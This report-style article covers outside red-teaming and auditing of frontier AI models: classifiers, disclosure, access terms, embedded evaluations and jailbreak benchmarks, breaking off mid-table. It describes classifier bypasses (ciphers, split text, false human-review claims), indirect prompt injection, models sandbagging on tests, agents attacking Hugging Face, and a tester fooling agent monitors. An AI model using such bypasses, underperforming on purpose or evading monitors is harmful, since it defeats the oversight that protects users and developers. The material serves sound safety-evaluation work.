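# Outside security testing of frontier AI models by security firms, cloud partners and investors

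## What outside testers look for, and who they are

Companies that train and release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, let outside security firms, government institutes and private individuals attack the models, or the computer systems around them, and report the weaknesses they find. This is called red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the DEF CON hacker conference hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

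In June 2026, a report by Amazon researchers led the US government to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model three days after its launch. Such reports are hard to compare because people in the field use "vulnerability" to mean three different things, each with a different owner and remedy.

### Three things called a vulnerability

The word can mean a jailbreak, a technique that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, automatic filters on requests and answers, limits on who may use the model, and monitoring for misuse. Normally only the developer can close a jailbreak, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer usually retrains a filter to recognise the technique, and the retrained filter then blocks some harmless requests that look similar. Anthropic retrained a filter after the Amazon report. According to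 its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

A vulnerability can also be a flaw in the developer's own products or systems, such as its apps, customer accounts or servers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take remote control within a user's session and impersonate that user. The law firm Burges Salmon puts the attack's success rate at about 50% and says OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. A developer can deploy fixes that fast because it runs the software on its own machines, so customers don't have to install anything.

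CAISI's attack combined ordinary software flaws with the hijacking of the agent. One way to hijack an agent is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post that the agent will come across during its task (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A patch fixes the software flaws, but correcting the model's tendency to obey planted text probably requires retraining, as fixing a jailbreak does. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red-teaming concentrates on the model and neglects the larger systems it runs in, and mixed attacks like CAISI's are a good reason to take the complaint seriously.

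A model can also help testers find flaws in somebody else's software. These are vulnerabilities in the older sense of the word, meaning flaws in a program that let someone do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is working code, or a set of steps, that uses such a flaw. Neither the tester nor the AI developer can repair the flaw. The program's maintainers have to write a patch, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, notes in *Why We Wrote This Guide* that customers often install a patch some time after it becomes available, and that some internet-connected devices need new firmware or even physical replacement. Finding flaws quickly with a model does not speed up these repairs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in May 2026 that an organisation could end up less secure if it finds flaws with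 AI and has no process for fixing them, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

One report can involve two of these at once. The Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, and the jailbroken model produced a set of software vulnerabilities. A statement that Amazon "found vulnerabilities" could therefore refer to the jailbreak or to the software vulnerabilities.

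Anthropic holds that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Google does not think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, arguing that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic had its new filter ready within three weeks of the government's order of 12 June, which supports their case on speed. However, the filter dealt with only one technique, and it blocked more requests from legitimate programmers.

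### How a safety classifier works

The filter that Anthropic retrained is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revises one. Staff write a set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, for what the classifier should block and what it should allow. They use the rules to develop training data, retrain the classifier on that data, and check that it still flags harmful content while letting more harmless content through.

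*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type in operation, which guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier assesses the request, then checks the answer in batches while the model is still writing it. Each check includes the request, because some answers look innocent without the question. Checking everything this closely takes a lot of computation, so a classifier that needs less computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges (about a tenth of traffic, in one version) to a more accurate one. The screening classifier can be over-suspicious because passing an exchange on does not mean refusing it.

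In the final version the cheap stage is a linear probe. While a model writes, it produces internal numbers called activations, and the probe turns a weighted sum of them into a score:

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations, W and b for values the probe learned in training, and σ for a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score estimates how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The developer sets a threshold, and exchanges that score above it go on to the second stage, which has its own threshold for blocking.

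Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces false negatives, which are harmful requests that get through, but increases false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. The first system of this family, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% for theirs. Per million exchanges, that is roughly 3,800 refusals compared with 500.

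An Anthropic spokesperson told the trade publication SecurityWeek in June 2026 that the company runs its classifiers separately from the model, so the classifiers stay on even if a user talks the model out of its own refusals. When a cyber classifier on Fable 5 fires, the user gets a notice and a weaker model answers instead.

### The safety margin

Weapons chemistry is a rare subject in ordinary conversation. Computer security is not. Programmers ask about flaws in their own code all day, and an attacker might put the same question about code that belongs to someone else. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

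- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should always block it.
- High-risk dual use, meaning work that professionals do with permission and criminals do without, such as developing exploits. The classifiers should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding a flaw that other tools can already find. Many of these requests go through, but the classifiers stop a large fraction.
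- Benign use, such as debugging or installing patches. Any block here is probably a mistake.

No classifier separates harmful from harmless requests exactly, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. These requests make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin catches harmful requests that look mild. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a technique that gets only slightly past the classifier unlocks only requests within the margin, which are of little use to an attacker.

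Overblocking harms legitimate users. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a retrained biology classifier, which in its own tests cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Developers can therefore reduce overblocking after launch by improving their classifiers. Some testers now check for overblocking too. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), written for the company Scale AI, counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure of the model.

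### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how far they reach past the margin. For example, a programmer might want help with the login page of a practice website she built. She rewords a request that the classifier would have blocked, and Fable 5 points out a flaw that she could have found with a free scanning tool. This is a minor jailbreak, the category in which Anthropic puts the Amazon technique.

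Suppose another wording gets the model to write a working exploit for that one type of flaw but fails for everything else she tries. She has found a narrow harmful jailbreak. Anthropic regards most of these as low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do.

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently gets past a model's safeguards on a majority of target questions in one specific domain, and Cunningham and colleagues adopt this definition. In security testing, an example might be a fixed opening paragraph that makes the model comply with whatever security request a tester types after it. A technique that is universal for chemical weapons by this definition may still fail completely on cyberattacks.

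A weakness of the scheme is that the developer decides where the margin ends and harm begins, and so which jailbreaks count as minor. That boundary also shifts as other models improve. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so an answer from Fable 5 stops counting as harmful once those models can find the same flaw.

### Coordinated disclosure

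A tester who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, and when. The standard practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the responsible party first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, called the embargo. The practice goes back to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet within 24 hours of its release on 2 November 1988, according to *The Morris Worm*. Administrators struggled even to exchange news about it. Clausing (2013), in *What were you doing 25 years ago (yesterday)?*, recalls taking his systems offline and having to telephone his colleagues. One result was the original CERT, a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, whose coordination centre, CERT/CC, has coordinated the disclosure of flaws since 1988. Many people used to call the practice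 "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that the centre dropped the word "responsible" because vendors and finders disagreed about what it meant. Vendors objected to publication before a patch existed, and finders objected to vendors who were slow to write one.

The routine depends on a vendor who can fix the flaw, and AI flaws do not always have one. CERT/CC once published a notice about a weakness in all classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard way of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. It had no obvious party to coordinate with, because the method's inventors had not deployed it in anyone's product and there was no easy way to tell which products used it. A tester who finds a jailbreak can at least identify the model's developer, but may have no way to report it. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies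 of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors offered no channel for reports and that only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Researchers also dispute the terms of several existing channels.

### Who does the testing

Contracted firms test models for a fee. Gray Swan, a start-up in Pittsburgh, stress-tests models before release for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Access to models can also attract firms. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, announced that the security firm, which started out in OpenAI's bug bounty, now looks for flaws in OpenAI's systems as a partner and has broader access to its frontier models. Large consultancies also test models. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic gave Accenture a role that includes red-teaming its models and testing their safeguards, and each company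 expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The two are also business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint centre inside Accenture for designing products around Claude.

Cloud partners host and sell a developer's model on their own clouds, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Claude. Because they sell the model, they have a strong reason to find its weaknesses before their customers do. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, so they stand to lose money if their own findings damage the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires, among other things, that an evaluator hold no equity in the company it evaluates. By that standard Amazon's testing is not independent, though it may still be very useful.

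Government institutes want to know how frontier models affect national security, and to get weaknesses fixed before many people use a model. Besides CAISI, the main one is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which found over a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. In its December 2025 report, which Computer Weekly covered, UK AISI said that every system it had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

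Non-profit evaluators want to inform the public about risk, so they care a great deal about the right to publish. METR, the best known, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Six of its staff now have near-employee access at Anthropic, and it has also signed an agreement with OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outside funding does not guarantee independence, and experts quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* worry that the developers still choose who reviews them.

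Bounty hunters are individuals who look for flaws in response to a standing offer of payment, often through a platform such as HackerOne. Gray Swan also runs a public contest, the Arena, which in October 2026 offered $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections. Prize money is one of several motives, since contestants can also earn training certificates and invitations to professional testing work, and Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 receives reports without paying for them. The best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill, and that fewer people are now able and willing to red-team frontier models.

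## How a testing engagement is arranged

A bounty hunter needs little more than an account and the programme's rules to start work. A tester who wants to examine an unreleased model, or the code a developer uses to monitor its models, needs the developer's consent, and the two sides agree the terms in a contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such contracts are usually one-offs and that the public rarely sees their terms. OpenAI, a partial exception, published excerpts from its contracts in November 2025, and several of its testers have since described the conditions they work under.

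### Choosing the tester and the task

The developer usually picks the tester, and the two agree on what to examine. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of assignment besides red-teaming. In one, an outside team applies its own methods to an open question, such as how well a model could carry out a cyberattack. In another, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their field and rate its help. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, specialists worked through their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

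In the remaining kind of assignment, outsiders review the developer's own experiments instead of running new ones. OpenAI arranged this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The company had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to find out what a malicious user could do with it. Few organisations outside the big AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment. The reviewers examined the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting other recommendations. Reviewers can catch a bad method this way, but they would struggle to notice a missing result because they depend on the experiments that the developer chose to run and show them.

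Some developers also want a say in which people take part. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, plans to send staff to OpenAI's offices in December 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must first approve each of them and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. This is a reasonable check on people who will handle unreleased models, but it would also let a company turn away a researcher who had criticised it, and outsiders could not easily tell why it had done so.

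The developer can also shape the scope before negotiations begin. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. The principles include time for the company to fix a finding before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Brundage and colleagues would give outsiders more freedom. They want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, and to adjust the scope when an unforeseen problem comes up.

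### Levels of access

At a minimum, a tester has access to the product that every customer uses. This is enough to demonstrate a jailbreak, because a single success proves that the technique works, but it is a poor basis for a favourable verdict. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on public products and information, and public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a developer's own tests or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

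Early access lets a tester examine a model or product before launch, so the developer can fix flaws before customers are exposed to them. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the team used it to learn how the system was built and later attacked the released product. CAISI found two flaws that it first thought were useless to an attacker, but it worked out how to exploit them after further analysis. Testing only the early version would have given weaker evidence about the released product, because a developer may change the model or its safeguards before launch.

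A developer can also hand over safeguards that are still in development. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of its safety classifiers, along with models at every level of protection from none to full. Testers could build an attack on an unprotected model and refine it against progressively stronger defences. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers also received descriptions of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on prohibited requests, which helped guide their search.

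Anthropic also showed the government testers the classifier scores. A tester who sees the scores can tell whether a new wording brought the request closer to the threshold and can improve an attack step by step, while an ordinary attacker learns at most whether the classifier blocked the request. This makes the test severe, but a successful attack may make the danger from outsiders look greater than it is, because they would have to find the same technique without the scores or the documents.

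Developers often use the term "helpful-only" for a model that answers any request, however harmful. Testers can use such a model to measure what the underlying system can do, and so how much harm might follow if every safeguard failed. If a model with safeguards does badly on a hacking exercise, the tester cannot always tell whether it lacks the skill or is holding back. Some models also sandbag, meaning they recognise a test and deliberately do worse than they could. OpenAI has given some testers the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, because signs of sandbagging may appear nowhere else. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the raw chain of thought, a version of the model without guardrails, and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

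Testing a finished model shortly before release doesn't tell a tester much about the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three things that such a test tends to miss. A model can do harm while the developer uses it internally, long before the public sees it. Much of the risk depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where its models run. And a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for signs that they deceive their developers, has an interest in this argument because it sells the kind of assessment it recommends. But the point about internal controls is hard to dispute, because nobody can inspect a company's monitoring through its public chatbot.

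In an earlier case, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents (METR, 2026). The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to succeed. These findings depended on access to internal systems, because the researcher had to know how Anthropic's monitoring worked and what it covered.

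Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. They place the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level, which they recommend as a baseline for all frontier AI. At the next level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. The upper two levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

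### Time and money

Deep access is of limited use to a tester who has no time to exploit it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit went to OpenAI to investigate. They had two days on site at first. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days. There was so much material that the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although its own report rated their judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. (The parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the limits on the work come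 from the investigators themselves.)

Anthropic also reports that single evaluations had some value, but that government testers found more complex weaknesses when they worked with its systems over a long period. In critical phases, the testers and the company were in contact every day.

OpenAI offers every outside assessor payment in money, free use of its models, or both, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some organisations decline payment. Transluce is taking no money for its work in December, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. OpenAI's rule prevents the crudest kind of pressure, but paid testers still have an interest in getting the next contract, and even unpaid testers depend on the developer for future access.

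### Permission to publish

Testers who work with OpenAI before a launch sign a non-disclosure agreement. Contract excerpts from 2025 let them use their work for non-commercial research, but they must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. The contracts define confidential information broadly, including the tester's own work, the output of any model not yet available to the public, and the terms of the agreement. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets. The same excerpt exempts research findings that come from the public version of a model, so a tester who found a flaw before launch could in principle reproduce it on the released model and publish without OpenAI's approval.

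OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR disclosed at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. Readers know about this review only because METR was able to disclose it. Lawyers can check for trade secrets and engineers can check facts, so the involvement of communications staff suggests OpenAI may also have cared how the post would look.

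Redaction does less damage when the tester can tell readers how much the missing passages matter. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of the risks from AI agents inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

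### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

METR had less freedom in its next large exercise at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each placed one researcher inside the company to try out embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work on a developer's premises and with its internal systems. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort and on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

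The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities in the systems OpenAI uses to monitor and restrict its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report on them, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. Outsiders cannot judge from the summary how serious the flaws were. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, though they could in some earlier evaluations. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

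OpenAI told the evaluators, METR and Redwood, that it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They had also assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, so their findings may not describe the current system. A developer's report of a fix is weaker evidence than a failed attempt to repeat the attack, and evaluators can only make that attempt if the contract provides for a return visit.

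In the pilot, two people with access to the code found flaws within three weeks, and OpenAI then said it had repaired them. A test of the public product could not have achieved this. Such a visit is clearly worthwhile for a company that wants to improve its own security, though the public learned much less from it.

### The four agreements of November 2026

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro reported that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord. OpenAI said assessors could receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Its agreements with the four organisations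 differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that its developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
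| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment; a longer assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, in order to find and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

METR may inspect versions of the model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. It may also inspect the records of the model's training and monitoring. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* the blogger thezvi points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the agreed scope is narrower. He calls the four organisations credible and the work valuable, but adds that none of them will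 check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair given who the main readers of that work will be.

OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code, datasets and training run results, including the model's reasoning and rewards where available, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

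OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

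This is not employee access in the ordinary sense, as Transluce acknowledges of its own pilot. In October, METR proposed a more exact standard, quoted by Mother Jones, that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly walking back Altman's promise. He is hardly a neutral witness, but he knew how such access worked in practice because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

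The publication terms, at least, are better than those of the summer. Both Apollo and Transluce can say so if OpenAI's redactions affect the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Transluce will also report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. It may not publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The complete findings, including any that are not made public, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above the company's management. Transluce can also take disputes to this committee.

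### Cloud partners

A cloud partner tests a model to decide whether to offer it and on what terms. It can attack the model through its own service, as any customer could, but hosting the model does not in itself let the partner see the developer's training records or internal monitoring. What the partner learns before launch therefore depends on what the developer agrees to share.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. Such a board brings together people who know the model and people who know the products that will use it. It is a poor substitute for an outside assessment because both companies expect to earn money from the release. Amazon has a similar conflict of interest because it owns a stake in Anthropic.

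### Keeping the assessor independent

OpenAI chose its four assessors, offers to pay outside testers as a matter of policy, and can remove material from their reports. These arrangements give assessors a reason to soften their findings, though they do not prove that any assessor has done so. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a favourable verdict is honest or timid. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that refuses such an offer can still assess the bidder fairly, but readers of its findings would want to know about the offer.

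Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. Developers could correct factual errors in a report but should have no undue influence on its conclusions. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the US board that supervises the auditors of public companies.

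OpenAI's November protocols already cover some of this, with provisions on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Payment is harder to reform. The paper calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An assessor can refuse the money, as Transluce does, but then someone else has to fund the work, and the developer still decides on access and redactions. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from more auditing. That is a reason to read the paper's case for a larger industry with some care, although several of its proposals would also restrict auditors.

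Developers fear that evaluators who work inside one company could carry its secrets to a rival, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times. The fear is plausible, since METR now has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the work on its own premises and devices, as OpenAI did in the summer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it could also show the most sensitive material to only part of the auditing team, under a stricter non-disclosure agreement, or have an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. These measures protect secrets without giving the developer a say over the conclusions.

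Control over interviews is more difficult, because a rule that protects secrets can also keep an assessor from speaking to employees who might say something awkward. As a compromise, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Employees may still hesitate to speak. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, and thezvi expects the firings to make others more cautious, whether or not the firings were justified.

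## Testing a model's safeguards, and what a clean result means

A safeguard test measures how hard it is to make a model help with something its developer forbids. If the testers find no way to do this, the safeguards may be strong, or the testers may have lacked the skill, time or access to break them. Developers often cite such a clean result as a reason to trust a new model, but the value of that result depends on how the testers searched.

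### How testers search for jailbreaks

In manual testing, an expert sends the model a forbidden request, studies the refusal and tries something else. Before OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, it gave four private red-teaming organisations more than a month to test them this way, with some automated help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the testers were looking for universal jailbreaks and could see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI is less concerned about jailbreaks that work for a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a new jailbreak for each one would make the attack slow and expensive.

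UK AISI uses the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak as a measure of a safeguard's strength. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI reported that this took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, but the testers eventually broke every system. A model's general capability was only weakly related to its resistance (R² = 0.097, or about a tenth of the variation). Davies concludes that safeguards improve when developers put engineering work into them, and that more capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak.

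Open competitions such as Gray Swan's Arena bring in many more attackers, and developers cite Gray Swan's results in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. A large group will try ideas that a small team would not think of. But contestants choose their targets by prize money, so a model that few people attacked can look stronger than it is. Gray Swan tests OpenAI's models, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. That tie is no reason to doubt a successful attack, which others can repeat, but it matters more when Gray Swan reports that an OpenAI model held up well.

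Software can try far more attacks than people can. Some programs work through a fixed list of attacks, while adaptive programs use the model's responses, or its internal workings if they have access to them, to improve the next attempt. A model that resists fixed attacks can do much worse against adaptive ones. In *aiXamine* (2026), a collection of automated safety tests, Google's Gemini 3 scored 95 and 96 out of 100 for robustness against two sets of fixed attacks but only 20 against an adaptive attack called PAIR. GPT-5 scored 99 and 97 on the fixed sets and 75 on PAIR, while Claude 4.5 still scored 96 on PAIR. Judged only by their fixed-attack scores, the three models would have seemed about equally safe.

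Test results also depend on the length of the conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over several messages. The largest difference in success rates was 55 percentage points, for Gemini 3 Pro. Cisco sells AI security products, but its warning against relying on single-message tests is consistent with the aiXamine results.

A large test produces too many answers for people to read, so testers often have another AI model judge which ones are harmful. It grades them against a rubric, a list of the harmful details that a useful answer would contain. Some testers also check whether a jailbroken model still works properly. OpenAI applied its best universal jailbreak to GPT-5.6 Sol with blocking turned off and tested it on CyberGym, a series of hacking exercises. The success rate was 83.0%, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak,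 so an attacker who got past the safeguards this way would have lost almost none of the model's skill.

### What the government institutes found in 2025

By September 2025, CAISI and UK AISI had found a range of ways past Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A false claim that a human had reviewed the exchange could get it past the classifier entirely. The testers also disguised requests with ciphers and split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless on their own. They built software that refined a weak jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one.

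Anthropic patched the flaw involving false notes and improved its detection of disguised text. One universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a form that the classifiers failed to recognise, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. A patch for that one technique would have been quicker, but attackers can often get around a narrow patch with a small variation.

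UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute retested the safeguards each time OpenAI strengthened them. In response to some of the institute's reports, OpenAI changed the software, changed how it enforced its rules, and trained the classifiers further. Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they uncovered configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testers would have missed these errors if they had examined only the model's answers.

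OpenAI gave UK AISI advantages that a criminal would not have. It switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts and let the testers read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. According to OpenAI, the institute thought that the safeguards became substantially stronger over these months. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak of the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

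The details come almost entirely from the two companies. UK AISI and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirmed the work in short statements and referred readers to the companies' posts. The findings are credible because the companies had no obvious reason to invent flaws in their own products, but their claims about how well the repairs worked deserve more caution.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

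In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published a test that anyone with its tools and a customer account could have run. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined in over 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. They ran all 1,500 against the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI.

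The attacks carried 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical, and outside experts had reviewed them to make sure the information requested was harmful whatever reason a user gave for wanting it. The other half were less technical and more openly malicious.

The team tested in stages because trying every attack on every request would have cost too much. Each attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters (54) of them. An AI grader checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details listed in a rubric.

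| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
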